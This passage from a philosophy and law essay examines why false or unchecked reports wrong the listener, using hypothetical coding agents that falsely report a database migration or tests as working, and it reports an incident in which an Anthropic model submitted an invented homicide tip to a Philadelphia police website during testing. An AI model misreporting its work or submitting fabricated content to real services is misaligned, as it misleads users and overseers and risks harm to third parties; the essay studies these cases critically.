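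Mahon notes that Faulkner's *What Is Wrong with Lying?* (2007) has much in common with Simpson's article. For Faulkner, the liar intends the listener to believe him simply because he has told her, which she will do only if she trusts him. This is wrong partly because he manipulates her. Nickel illustrates the point with Bob, who tells his date Anna that he is divorced from the woman he lives with. They are still married, and Bob uses Anna's trust to get her to go out with him, rightly thinking she would refuse if she knew.

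| Account | Ground: why the complaint belongs to the listener | Trigger: what brings the wrong about | Unchecked reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grotius | She has a right to judge freely | The speaker's words differ from his thought | Unclear for version 2, doubtful for version 3 |
| Chisholm and Feehan | She has a right to expect that he believes what he asserts | He believes it is false or not true | Neither, though Lee's wording includes version 2 |
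| Fried | He has implicitly promised her that it is true | He believes it is false | Neither counts as a lie, though both break the promise |
| Simpson | He appeals to her trust and uses it against her | He presents a belief he lacks, in order to deceive | Version 2 nearly, version 3 to a degree |
| Faulkner | He manipulates her through her trust | He believes it is false and means to deceive | Neither |

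### Betraying trust and abusing it

These philosophers need not claim that the listener's trust creates the speaker's obligation. O'Neil uses the case of Sara and the mice to argue that trust alone cannot create it. Suppose Sara now encourages Andy to rely on her but openly reserves the right to change her mind. If she changes it, she owes him a warning or a substitute, but she still need not feed the mice herself. If she promises without reservation to feed them, she does have to feed them. But then her obligation comes from the promise, and she would have it even if Andy did not trust her at all.

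O'Neil concludes that a betrayal of trust always accompanies some other wrong. To trust someone in the relevant way is to think she has an obligation and expect her to respect it. This expectation honours her, and O'Neil thinks she should be grateful for it and live up to it. If Sara breaks a promise to Andy, she therefore wrongs him twice, once by breaking it and once by betraying his trust that she would keep it. He can complain of the betrayal only if he trusted her and she knew it. If she wrongs him in something he never trusted her with, he can't complain of betrayal.

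For false reports, this means the user's trust cannot by itself turn an unchecked report into a wrong. If the agent owed it to her to run the tests before reporting success, and she trusted it to do so, then skipping them betrayed her trust just as lying would have. If it owed her only sincerity, the agent in version 3 did not betray her trust, even if she feels let down. The dispute is then about what speakers owe their listeners, which might be sincerity, care or truth.

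O'Neil distinguishes betraying trust from abusing it. He thinks abuse better explains what makes lying special among ways of deceiving people, but he extends that explanation to all deceit through communication. For example, an agent that ran no tests might write, "None of the tests I ran failed." This is strictly true, but the agent has invited the user to take its word and has used her trust to mislead her, much as a liar would.

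*On the morality of deception* (1993), an article about doctors and patients, defends a sharper contrast between lying and other deception. It replies to David Bakhurst, who thinks that lying is wrong because it infringes a person's autonomy and that other kinds of deception infringe it just as much. The article argues that lying endangers trust in a way other deception does not. On this view, lying to patients abuses their trust, while intentionally deceiving them in other ways need not. The case of the agent that wrote "None of the tests I ran failed" makes it hard to draw the line exactly there, because a patient who heard the equivalent from a surgeon would surely feel that the surgeon had abused her trust.

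The agent in version 2 arguably also abuses the user's trust. She believes the report because she assumes the agent has some idea whether it is true, and the agent lets her keep assuming this. This is harder to say of version 3, where the agent may not have noticed how unreliable its opinion was.

### When the listener does not trust the speaker

A lie to someone who doesn't believe it looks like a problem for the view that lying is wrong because it betrays trust. Suppose the agent in version 1 lies to a user who has stopped believing anything it says, and she runs the tests herself. By O'Neil's conditions, the agent has not betrayed her trust, because she didn't trust it.

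Simpson can still say that the agent lied to a distrustful user. On his account, a lie succeeds fully if the listener comes to believe what the liar says, and partly if she thinks the liar is sincere but mistaken. Even if she isn't fooled, the liar has still lied if she sees that he wants her to take him as sincere. For Simpson, a liar needs only to invoke trust, not to gain it, so the distrustful user can complain that the agent tried to exploit her.

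Chisholm and Feehan have more trouble with open distrust. They hold that a speaker asserts something only if he thinks the circumstances justify the listener in believing that he accepts it. In an example from Kant, a robber demands to know where a man keeps his money. Mahon explains that, on Chisholm and Feehan's definitions, if the man knows the robber won't believe his answer, he asserts nothing and so cannot be lying. This might be a welcome excuse for people who mislead robbers and murderers. But it would also mean that the agent could not lie to a user about its reports once she had told it that she no longer believed them, and it seems wrong that she should lose her protection by being sensibly cautious.

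Nickel has a simpler explanation of the distrustful user's complaint. If a neighbour kills the tree in your front yard, you have a special right to rebuke him because you were the target of what he did, whether or not you ever trusted him. Nickel thinks the same is true of someone who receives a lie. O'Neil also notes that a client who distrusts her lawyer can be the victim of a breach of professional duty, though not of a betrayal of trust. So the distrustful user still has a complaint, but it can't be that her trust was betrayed.

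A barefaced lie is an even harder case, because the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe it. In Thomas Carson's example, a student who has plainly cheated tells the dean that he did not. He knows that the dean is sure of his guilt but does not punish students who refuse to confess. A coding agent would do the equivalent if it wrote "All tests pass" directly under output showing that three of them failed.

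Simpson calls untruths of this sort lies in a different sense of the word, in which someone simply says what he knows is untrue. He mentions statements to an enemy in wartime, and observes that people often make such statements for the benefit of onlookers. This fits the agent's report, since the user can see the failures but her manager may read only the last line. Carson considers the student an ordinary liar, because a person who asserts something guarantees that it is true, and can do so without hoping that anyone will believe it. Lackey (2013) accepts that people can lie without intending to deceive the listener, but argues that philosophers should not therefore treat lying and deception as unconnected.

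It is hard to find a betrayal of trust in the student's denial. The dean may reasonably be angry, but at something more like contempt, since the student has given his word in a way that shows he doesn't care what it is worth. A user who reads "All tests pass" below three test failures also hasn't received the report she asked for. These are real complaints, but they don't depend on trust in the speaker.

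### Readers nobody addressed

The opposite problem arises when someone trusts a speaker and loses by it, but the speaker was not addressing them. Grotius held that if the person addressed is not deceived, the speaker does not lie merely because someone else draws a false conclusion. Simpson agrees. In an example he takes from Chisholm and Feehan, Alice and Bruce know that Clive can overhear them. Hoping to deceive Clive, Alice tells Bruce there are no police on the road, though she and Bruce both know there are. Simpson says she has not lied to Clive, because she never openly presented herself to him as sincere.

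Nickel changes the story of Bob and Anna to test how far this goes. Bob tells the same lie to another woman instead, in a text message that Anna secretly reads. Anna believes it, goes out with him and is as badly off as before. She can no longer complain that Bob tried to manipulate *her*, but she can still make a different sort of moral complaint.

Lackey had used an eavesdropper case, much like Owens's, to argue against the trust-based accounts of belief. Ben tells Kate some office gossip while Earl listens unseen, and Lackey argues that Earl has as much reason to believe it as Kate does. Nickel accepts this about Earl's reasons. He also thinks that Earl can trust Ben in the full sense, by expecting him to meet his obligation to speak truthfully to Kate. But Earl is not entitled to challenge Ben as Kate is, which Nickel explains by norms of privacy, since the conversation excludes an eavesdropper.

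Few readers of an agent's report are eavesdroppers in this sense. Nickel points out that a speaker may know a bystander can hear and have no wish to exclude him. Hinchman goes further and allows that a writer can tell something to all the readers of a journal. A summary that an agent adds to a project's shared history is arguably meant for anyone who later works on the project. If so, a new colleague who reads "The migration works" a month later and loses a day because it is false has the same kind of complaint as the original user. A competitor who steals a copy of the project and builds on it does not have that complaint, even if he loses more time.

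Actual trust seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the complaint, because the distrustful user has a complaint without having trusted, and Earl can trust without acquiring a complaint like Kate's. An invitation to trust explains these cases better, because the agent invites the distrustful user's trust and Ben does not invite Earl's. Hinchman, Moran and Simpson can all give this explanation. It also favours the user in versions 2 and 3, because the agent gives her exactly the same invitation as the lying agent does. It is much harder to say whether the agent misuses the invitation to the same extent.

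### One ground or several

The barefaced lie is a problem even for accounts based on an invitation to trust, because the student doesn't really invite the dean to trust him. Falbo, who argues in *Dialogue* that lies are objectionable in different ways, has the easiest reply. A pluralist like her can say that Bob's lie to Anna betrays her trust, that the student's denial shows contempt, and that neither explanation has to cover both cases. Schmetkamp (2010) moves toward this pluralism in *Was ist falsch an der Lüge* ("What is wrong with the lie?"). She argues that philosophers usually focus on the liar and his reasons, and that attending to the listener brings out two principles, trust and respect for the listener as an autonomous person.

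Pluralism makes the trust-based accounts easier to defend, because a lie in which nobody's trust is at stake no longer refutes them. They can still be true of the ordinary lie in version 1, where the user believed the agent. But pluralism also weakens one argument that unchecked reports are as bad as lies. If betrayed trust were all that was wrong with any lie, showing that an unchecked report betrays trust would strongly support the claim that it is as bad. If lies are wrong for several reasons, an unchecked report could be wrong for only one of them. The agent in version 3 may have betrayed the user's trust as badly as a liar would, but it did not set out to manipulate her, and she might reasonably hold manipulation against the liar alone.

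## Accounts that find the wrong in damaged reliance, and the law of misrepresentation

A user can lose a day to an agent's false report about a database migration without trusting the agent. She may treat the agent like a weather forecast, and have built on the migration because its reports are usually right. She can't complain of betrayal, but on a reliance-based account she was still wronged, because the agent gave her a false picture of her database and she acted on it. Like trust-based accounts, this one is listener-centred, but it requires less of the listener, who only has to act on the report or be likely to.

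### Scanlon's principles

The most useful philosophical version of this idea comes from the chapter on promises in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon argues that the wrong of breaking a promise doesn't depend on a social practice, though some philosophers think it is wrong because it abuses a useful one. In his example, a man stranded in a strange land throws his spear, which lands across a river. A stranger appears on the far bank, and the stranger's boomerang has landed on the man's side. The man gestures to make the stranger expect a swap. The stranger throws back the spear, and the man walks off with it. The two share no language and no custom of promising, but the man has still wronged the stranger.

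Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he proposes several about the expectations people create in one another. Principle M, on manipulation, covers the man with the spear. Without special justification, A may not get B to do something by leading B to expect a return that A doesn't intend to make, if A can foresee that B will suffer a significant loss.

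Principle D requires people, whatever their intentions, to take due care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when they have good reason to believe that others would suffer significant loss by relying on those expectations. Principle L requires anyone who has created such an expectation, intentionally or negligently, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning is often enough. Someone who has carelessly let a neighbour expect help with the harvest can tell her early that he isn't coming. He has to turn up only if he has promised.

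All these principles concern what the speaker is going to do, whereas "The migration works" is about a database. To extend them to reports, we have to replace "what one will do" with "how things are" and ask whether people still have the same reasons to accept the principles. The listener's reasons hardly change, because a user who builds on tables that don't exist loses as much whether the agent led her to expect that it would create them or told her that it had.

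The speaker's reasons change more. Someone who says what he will do can make it true by doing it, but someone who reports what happened yesterday can only check before he speaks or admit that he hasn't. The listener may also have other ways to find out. A passer-by who says that the last train leaves at eleven has not taken responsibility for knowing the timetable, and a traveller who relies on his remark to get to a job interview is partly to blame if she misses the train. People could reasonably reject a principle that required careful checking before every casual remark.

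So the extended principle has to be narrower. It is plausible when the speaker is better placed than the listener to know whether a statement is true, offers it for her to act on, and has reason to think she will lose significantly if it is false. A coding agent that has just migrated a database usually meets these conditions, because it did the work, can run the tests, and is writing to someone who is waiting to build on the result.

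Principle D, extended in this way, separates the unchecked reports from the honest mistake, because the agents in versions 1, 2 and 3 did not take due care and the agent in version 4 did. This holds whether or not "probably fine" amounts to a belief. An agent could also satisfy the principle without running the tests by saying "I have not run the tests", which would protect the user from a false expectation.

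An extended Principle M covers the lie in version 1 only if the agent lied to get the user to do something. An agent that lies just to finish the conversation may not care what she does next. Principle D also does not cover lies with trivial stakes. Scanlon did not write these principles to explain lying in general, and they would make a poor theory of it, but they explain why a careless speaker who says what he thinks can still wrong the person who acts on it.

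### A report nobody acted on

On the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip about a sighting it had invented to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where Philadelphia police collect information about old homicides. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. But the page described no suspect, and the model had left the name and contact boxes blank.

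Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other incidents as having "minimal real-world impact". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company thought, from the transcript, that the model was writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change its view.

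The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets tips, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The department still said its safeguards did not lessen the seriousness of an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

On a speaker-centred account, the verdict depends on whether the model asserted anything. Someone who types a made-up name into a form to test it is not lying about his name, and if Anthropic's reading is right, the tip was similar. If the model did assert what it wrote, the tip was a lie, and so worse than an unchecked report, because a speaker can be agnostic about whether a migration works but hardly about whether it remembers seeing a man in a Philadelphia street. Anat Lior, a law professor writing in PhillyVoice,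 thinks the model produced the sort of text that tips usually contain, regardless of whether it was true. This is close to the indifference that Peet criticises in Samantha, but Lior also says the model has no common sense, which makes it odd to blame its character.

Pennsylvania's criminal offence of making a false report also depends on what "a person" knows (Geo News, 2026). It includes giving the police information about an incident when the person "knows he has no information" about it. That would cover a human who, like the agent in version 2, knows that they have no information.

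A trust-based account has more trouble explaining the wrong. Nobody at the department believed the tip, so the model did not betray anybody's trust. A tip line also takes anonymous messages from strangers, and FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* says a human normally reviews every one. Accounts based on the invitation to trust do better, since the police objected to a made-up witness asking them to take its word. But these accounts have to explain how sample content can invite trust. Perhaps it is enough that the tip looked exactly like an invitation from the department's side.

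If a reliance-based account requires actual loss, it implies that the false tip wronged no one, because the police did nothing in response. The account can avoid this bad result by considering risk. Principle D requires speakers to take care when they speak, so a speaker can breach it even if a filter later catches the message. A false lead in a murder case could send detectives to the wrong street or draw suspicion onto an innocent person. City officials made a similar argument, saying that fabricated tips create risks even when their systems block them. The risk also grows with use. Lior calculates that if agents did a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks would happen about 100 times a day.

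The risk version places the failure of care with Anthropic, which sent a model to live websites with a list of prohibitions that didn't mention forms. One can criticise this without knowing what the model had in mind. The risk version also makes the "sample content" explanation much less important. Someone who tests a telephone by reporting an invented fire to the fire brigade isn't excused because the call was a test.

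Principle L also helps with the department's complaint about the delay. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News, though PhillyVoice gives 8 October. A duty to prevent loss covers those nine days or so. The 72 days before Anthropic noticed fall under Principle D, if taking care includes checking what one's agents have sent.

Some philosophers doubt that exposing a person to a risk that never materialises wrongs her, and anyone who accepts the police complaint on the risk version has to disagree with them. The risk version also makes the complaint depend on what could have happened to the listener rather than on what did. Even so, it seems the best explanation of why the tip was serious. The filter would also have caught an advertisement for watches, but no detective would have acted on the advertisement if it had got through.

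### How much care?

Scanlon's principle leaves open how much care is due, how large a loss is significant, and how far a user should protect herself. Japa Pallikkathayil's *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010) gives a reason to think that private reflection alone cannot answer such questions.

She argues against a reading of Kant by Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill (not the O'Neil who wrote *Betraying Trust*). They take Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, to rule out treating people in ways they could not possibly consent to. Deception is a natural example because a person who knew enough to agree to it would no longer be deceived, so the victim never has the chance to agree or refuse.

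When an agent knowingly reports a false success, its user thinks she is deciding whether to build on a working database, so she cannot agree to what is really going on. This reading fits less well when the agent reports success without checking, although that user hasn't agreed to build on an untested database either.

Pallikkathayil replaces the consent test with an interpretation that ties the formula to Kant's political theory. She concludes that the content of many moral duties depends on political philosophy, and even on the results of political decisions. If the duty not to deceive is one of these, public rules may partly determine how carefully a speaker must check and who bears the loss if he doesn't. The law of misrepresentation would then help to define speakers' duties as well as enforce them. The common law has dealt with these questions for a long time, and it distinguishes between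 careless and dishonest speakers more finely than most philosophers do.

### Deceit

Deceit is the common-law wrong of causing someone loss by a fraudulent statement. *Deceit The Lie of the Law*, a treatise on the subject, calls this tort "grounded in morality". A claimant must show that the defendant dishonestly made a false statement, intending the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant did so and suffered loss as a result. A lie that nobody acts on is not deceit, so the Philadelphia police would have no claim in deceit even against a human hoaxer. The wrong therefore lies in the listener's damaged reliance, but the law recognizes it only if the speaker was dishonest.

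In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled what state of mind the tort of deceit requires. An Act of Parliament let a tramway company use horses and, if the Board of Trade consented, steam. The directors assumed they would get consent and issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power. Henry Peek relied on the prospectus and bought shares. The Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for the claim, but the House of Lords reversed the decision.

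Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it is true or false. He thought recklessness was a case of not believing, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can have no real belief in it. An honest belief is a defence even if the speaker had poor grounds for it, so the directors, who honestly believed their prospectus, had not committed fraud.

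The agent in version 2 has no belief about the migration, so a human who made the same report in that state would be as liable for deceit as one who had seen the tests fail. The agent in version 3 looks more like the directors, who won their case although they also expected things to turn out well and reported the expected result as a fact.

But Herschell added that if he thought a speaker had shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoided inquiring into them, he would hold that honest belief was absent and that the speaker was "just as fraudulent as if he had knowingly stated that which was false". He also said that weak grounds can be evidence that a speaker never held the belief he claims. So an agent that skipped the tests because it feared what they would show could not use its optimism as a defence, though one that skipped them out of laziness probably could. Parliament found the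 general rule too lenient for company directors, and in 1890 it made them liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

American law draws the line slightly differently. Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that the matter is not as he represents it. It is also fraudulent if he lacks the confidence in its accuracy that he states or implies, or knows that he lacks the basis that he states or implies.

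The fault in version 3 is overstated confidence, because the agent thought the migration was probably fine but said flatly that it worked. The rule about a missing basis could cover both unchecked reports, but only if "The migration works" implies that the agent tested it. A court could reasonably say that it does when the speaker has just done the job and had the tests available. Section 526 therefore makes fraud depend on the speaker's mind without asking whether "probably fine" is a belief, a question that several philosophical definitions of lying have trouble answering. The speaker only has to compare how sure he is with how sure he sounds.

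### Negligent statements

For 75 years after *Derry v Peek*, English judges were reluctant to hold people liable for careless statements unless there was a contract or some other special duty. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) changed this. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, asked through its bank whether its client Easipower could pay its bills. Easipower's bankers, Heller, replied that the company was good for its ordinary business engagements, but that they gave the information without responsibility. Easipower collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000.

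The disclaimer defeated the claim, but the House of Lords said that a duty of care could have arisen without it, because someone who gives information may have to take care over it if he knows the recipient is reasonably relying on his skill or judgement. Lord Reid said that a person who is asked for information, and knows the asker trusts him to be careful, has three choices. He can keep silent, he can answer with a clear warning that he accepts no responsibility or has not made the inquiries a careful answer would need, or he can simply answer. If he simply answers, he accepts some responsibility for taking care.

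These are much the same choices that Principle D leaves the agent. "It should work, but I have not run the tests" is Lord Reid's warning almost word for word. An agent that writes "The migration works" has chosen the plain answer, and on this reasoning a human contractor who did so would be required to take reasonable care. Lord Reid's idea of accepting responsibility also resembles Moran's account of telling, except that Moran's speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what he says and Lord Reid's speaker only for taking reasonable care.

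Section 552 of the Restatement states a similar rule. It covers people who, in the course of their business or with a financial interest in a transaction, supply false information to guide others in their business. If they don't take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it, they are liable for the money that others lose by justifiably relying on it. The claimant must belong to the limited group whom the speaker meant to guide, or knew his recipient meant to guide, and must have relied on the information in the transaction that the speaker meant to influence or one much like it. A colleague who takes over the database might therefore qualify, but the competitor who steals a copy would not.

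### Consumer law

American consumer law goes further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that any consumer actually relied on what it said. In a 1983 policy statement, the agency defined a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

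The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims about their products before making them. An untested claim can break this rule even if it turns out to be true, though on most philosophical accounts it would not then wrong the customer. In 2024, for example, the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. But that case was about a company's claims about its AI, and a rule for advertisements may not transfer easily to a single message that an agent sends about a database.

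| Rule | Trigger | Must someone have acted on the statement? | Versions covered, if a human made the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit (*Derry v Peek*) | The speaker has no honest belief that it is true | Yes, and lost by it | 1 and 2; version 3 if he avoided the tests so as not to know |
| Fraud (Restatement, section 526) | The speaker disbelieves it, or has less confidence or basis than he implies | Yes, and lost by it | 1 and 2, and probably 3 |
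| Negligent misrepresentation (*Hedley Byrne*; Restatement, section 552) | The speaker did not take reasonable care | Yes, and lost by it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| FTC deception | The statement is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers | No | Potentially all four |

None of these rules requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, as the standard definition of lying does. *Derry v Peek* comes closest, but it also treats a speaker as fraudulent if they have no belief about whether the statement is true.

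### What the claimant recovers

The distinction between deceit and negligence still matters a good deal because it affects how much the speaker must pay. In English law, a speaker who commits deceit is liable for all the loss that flows directly from the transaction, even if it was unforeseeable. A careless speaker is normally liable only for foreseeable kinds of loss within the scope of their duty.

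*Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996) shows how large the gap can be. Smith New Court, a share dealer, bought a large block of shares in Ferranti after the seller's side lied about rival bids. Neither side knew that Ferranti was already the victim of a separate and much bigger fraud. When this came out, the shares collapsed. The Court of Appeal awarded only the difference between the price paid and the market price that day, about £1.2 million. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's award of about £10.8 million, so the liars also paid for a collapse they had not caused. Lord Steyn defended the wider measure partly as a deterrent and partly on moral grounds, since he thought an intentional wrongdoer should bear more of the risk.

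The victim's own carelessness can also reduce the damages for negligence, but in English law a liar cannot use it as a defence. So if the user could have run the tests in a minute, a careless contractor could argue that she should bear part of the loss, whereas one who had watched the tests fail could not.

The Restatement makes a similar distinction. The victim of either fraud or careless misrepresentation can recover her out-of-pocket loss and what she lost by relying on the statement. In a business transaction, the victim of fraud may also claim the benefit of the bargain, meaning what she would have had if the statement had been true. American courts can add punitive damages for fraud but seldom do so for simple carelessness.

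For an ordinary lost day these rules produce much the same sum, since anybody can foresee that a user will build on a migration she thinks has worked. The sums differ if the loss is unusual or the user was careless too. This suggests that the law treats the user's basic complaint, that she acted on a false report and should not have to pay for it, as the same whether the report was careless or dishonest, and adds further liability for lying.

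English law once went further. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a person who enters a contract because of the other party's false statement can recover damages unless that party proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. In *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991), the Court of Appeal read the Act as giving such a claimant the same generous measure of damages as a victim of fraud. Many lawyers think the decision was a mistake because it makes careless people pay as if they had committed fraud. A report that a job is finished usually comes after the contract is made, so the Act would seldom help the user with the broken migration.

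### Chatbots in court

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) applied the law of negligence to something a chatbot wrote. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about flights. It told him he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare retroactively by applying within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued. He bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the normal price and applied in time, but the airline refused. It did not give the reduced fare for travel that had already taken place, and a page the chatbot had linked to made this clear.

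Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

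The tribunal then found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, the statement was false, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The airline argued that he could have found the right rule through the link, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

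The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada didn't have to decide what the chatbot believed, or whether it could believe anything, because the carelessness was Air Canada's. The damages were based on reliance, so Moffatt got the difference between the fare he paid and the one he had been led to expect, and nothing for having been misled while grieving. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it applies ordinary negligence law, which would fit a false report by a coding agent fairly well if the provider's contract didn't exclude liability.

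An organisation may be liable even if its chatbot had no authority to promise anything. According to Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a chatbot's answer may fail to change the terms of a contract and still mislead a customer who reasonably relied on it. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends partly on what the article calls the "reliance environment", meaning where the organisation put the chatbot, what information it can access, what it invites people to ask and whether it communicates uncertainty. A coding agent that has access to the user's files, does the work itself and announces the result gives the user far more reason to rely on it than a public chatbot that looks up opening hours.

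In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money. The journalist had seen warnings that the system could be wrong, soon worked out that the story was false and never published it. Among other reasons, the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had shown no negligence and no damage. Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, not the person who receives it, but here too it mattered that the reader did not believe the output.

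German courts disagree about whose statement an AI answer is. In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had linked two publishers to fraud with claims that none of the cited sources made. Google argued that users could check the sources, but the court found that the summary read as a self-contained statement. On 24 September the Regional Court of Aachen followed Munich in the case of a local doctor. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* explains that Google's AI Mode had attributed another man's criminal proceedings to the doctor, combining accurate facts into a false account of him. The court issued an emergency order without first hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

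A Berlin court had taken the opposite view in June, treating AI Overviews as a new format for search results and not as Google's own statements. The cases differ, since the Berlin summary accurately repeated what other sites said. No higher court has settled the disagreement. A coding agent's report on its own work is closer to the Munich and Aachen cases, because the agent is the only source of the claim.

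Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, reviews four recent cases from China, Germany and the United States and concludes that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing the risk of such errors. This responsibility is a duty of care, so breaching it is negligence rather than deceit. A law and technology group at Dublin City University wants to go further, as Pappas reports in *Παγκόσμιος υπεραπατεώνας η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial intelligence, a global super-swindler"). It argues that if a misleading statement would be fraud coming from a human, courts should judge it by analogous criteria when it comes from a generative AI system. The group mainly objects that these systems present uncertain claims confidently and hide the uncertainty from the user.

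A human who did that knowingly would fall under section 526, because he would have less confidence than he implied. But to apply the proposal to an AI system, a court needs to decide whose confidence to compare with the words. It could look at the model, which may have an internal measure of how likely its answer is to be right, or at the company, which may know from its own tests how often the model's reports are false. A company that knows its agent often reports success without checking, and lets it keep doing so in the same confident tone, is in a worse position than Air Canada, which was only careless about its website.

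## What a listener may expect: sincerity, care or truth

Chisholm and Feehan thought that a listener may expect a speaker to believe what he asserts. Lord Reid thought that someone who asks for information may sometimes expect the speaker to take care over it, and Moran holds that a speaker answers for the truth of what he asserts. They can all agree that a complaint about a false report belongs to the listener, because they all hold that the speaker owes her something. But they disagree about what he owes her, so listener-centred accounts give different verdicts on an agent that never ran the tests.

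A listener is entitled to something from a speaker if she can demand it and can complain if she doesn't get it. If she is entitled to sincerity, the speaker must believe his report. If she is entitled to care, he must have taken reasonable care to find out whether the report is true. If she is entitled to truth, the report must be true.

| What the user is entitled to | Version 1: saw the tests fail | Version 2: no check, no view | Version 3: no check, assumes it is fine | Version 4: faulty tests passed |
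|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | breached | breached | met | met |
| Care | breached | breached | breached | met |
| Truth | breached | breached | breached | breached |

The liar in version 1 breaches the entitlement to care even though that agent ran the tests and learned what the user needed to know. An inquiry is no use to her if the agent keeps the result to itself, so she can demand a report that rests on careful inquiry. "The migration works" contradicts everything this agent found. A pharmacist who looks up the right dose and writes down a different one fails to take care of the patient in the same way.

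The table counts "probably fine" as a belief that the migration works. If it falls short of that, version 3 breaches sincerity too.

A report can be sincere, careful or true without being the other two. The contractor who tests thoroughly and reports that the migration will work, but superstitiously expects it to fail, gives the user a careful and true report that isn't sincere. An agent that skips the tests and happens to be right tells her the truth without taking care.

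### Sincerity and the conventions of language

A speaker can always offer sincerity, even when he can't promise anything else. A passer-by who says the last train leaves at eleven may not know the timetable well, and nobody expects him to look it up, but he can at least say what he thinks. So sincerity is a plausible minimum that speakers owe to anyone they tell something. It is harder to show why the listener has a right to it.

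In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler asks why lying is worse than misleading someone with a true remark. Berstler objects to accounts that simply posit a listener's right that applies only to assertions, because they don't explain why the right doesn't apply to hints as well. Berstler's own explanation starts from the philosopher David Lewis's theory of meaning, on which the sentence "Snow is white" means what it does partly because English speakers keep to two conventions. Under the convention of Truthfulness, people assert the sentence only if they believe that snow is white. Under the convention of Trust, people who hear the assertion come to believe that snow is white, unless they have a reason not to.

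Everybody who uses a language benefits from these conventions, and Berstler argues that people who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme, and take part in it voluntarily, ought to do their share. Suppose the members of a department take turns bringing snacks to a weekly tea. If one member eats the snacks every week but never brings any, he wrongs the others, even though the tea would carry on without his contribution. The liar similarly relies on other people's truthfulness without contributing her own. This also explains what is wrong with the cheating student's barefaced lie to the dean, which caused trouble for accounts based on trust. The student has been unfair even though he fooled nobody.

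The agent with no view about the migration breaks the convention of Truthfulness because it asserts something it doesn't believe. The optimistic agent in version 3 follows the convention. Berstler says that speakers also give up the right to make reckless assertions, meaning those made with no regard for the truth, but it isn't clear that an agent with a hopeful opinion has *no* regard for the truth.

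But the fairness argument may support more than sincerity. If speakers always said what they believed but hardly ever checked it, listeners would soon have good reason to stop believing them, and the convention of Trust would be in danger. Listeners can reasonably believe what they hear only because speakers are usually right as well as sincere. A speaker who doesn't bother to check therefore seems to rely on other people's checking, much as a liar relies on their truthfulness.

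But on Berstler's account the liar wrongs every member of the language community, and the person who hears the lie has an extra claim only because she is one of them. The user can still complain that the agent deceived her, but Berstler thinks she would have an equally strong complaint if it had misled her with a true remark. So the argument gives a reason for sincerity, and perhaps for care, but it doesn't show that the agent owes either to this user in particular.

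### Why good intentions are not enough

The strongest reason to think that the user is entitled to more than sincerity is that a report is supposed to be useful to her. The British philosopher Bernard Williams develops this thought in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagines a simple society, the State of Nature, whose members need to pool what they know. To do so, they need sincerity and accuracy in one another. Sincerity is, to begin with, a disposition to make sure that what one asserts is what one believes. Accuracy is the care and reliability that lead a person to true beliefs. Williams says that to depend on one another's word, people need informants who are "not just sincere but correct".

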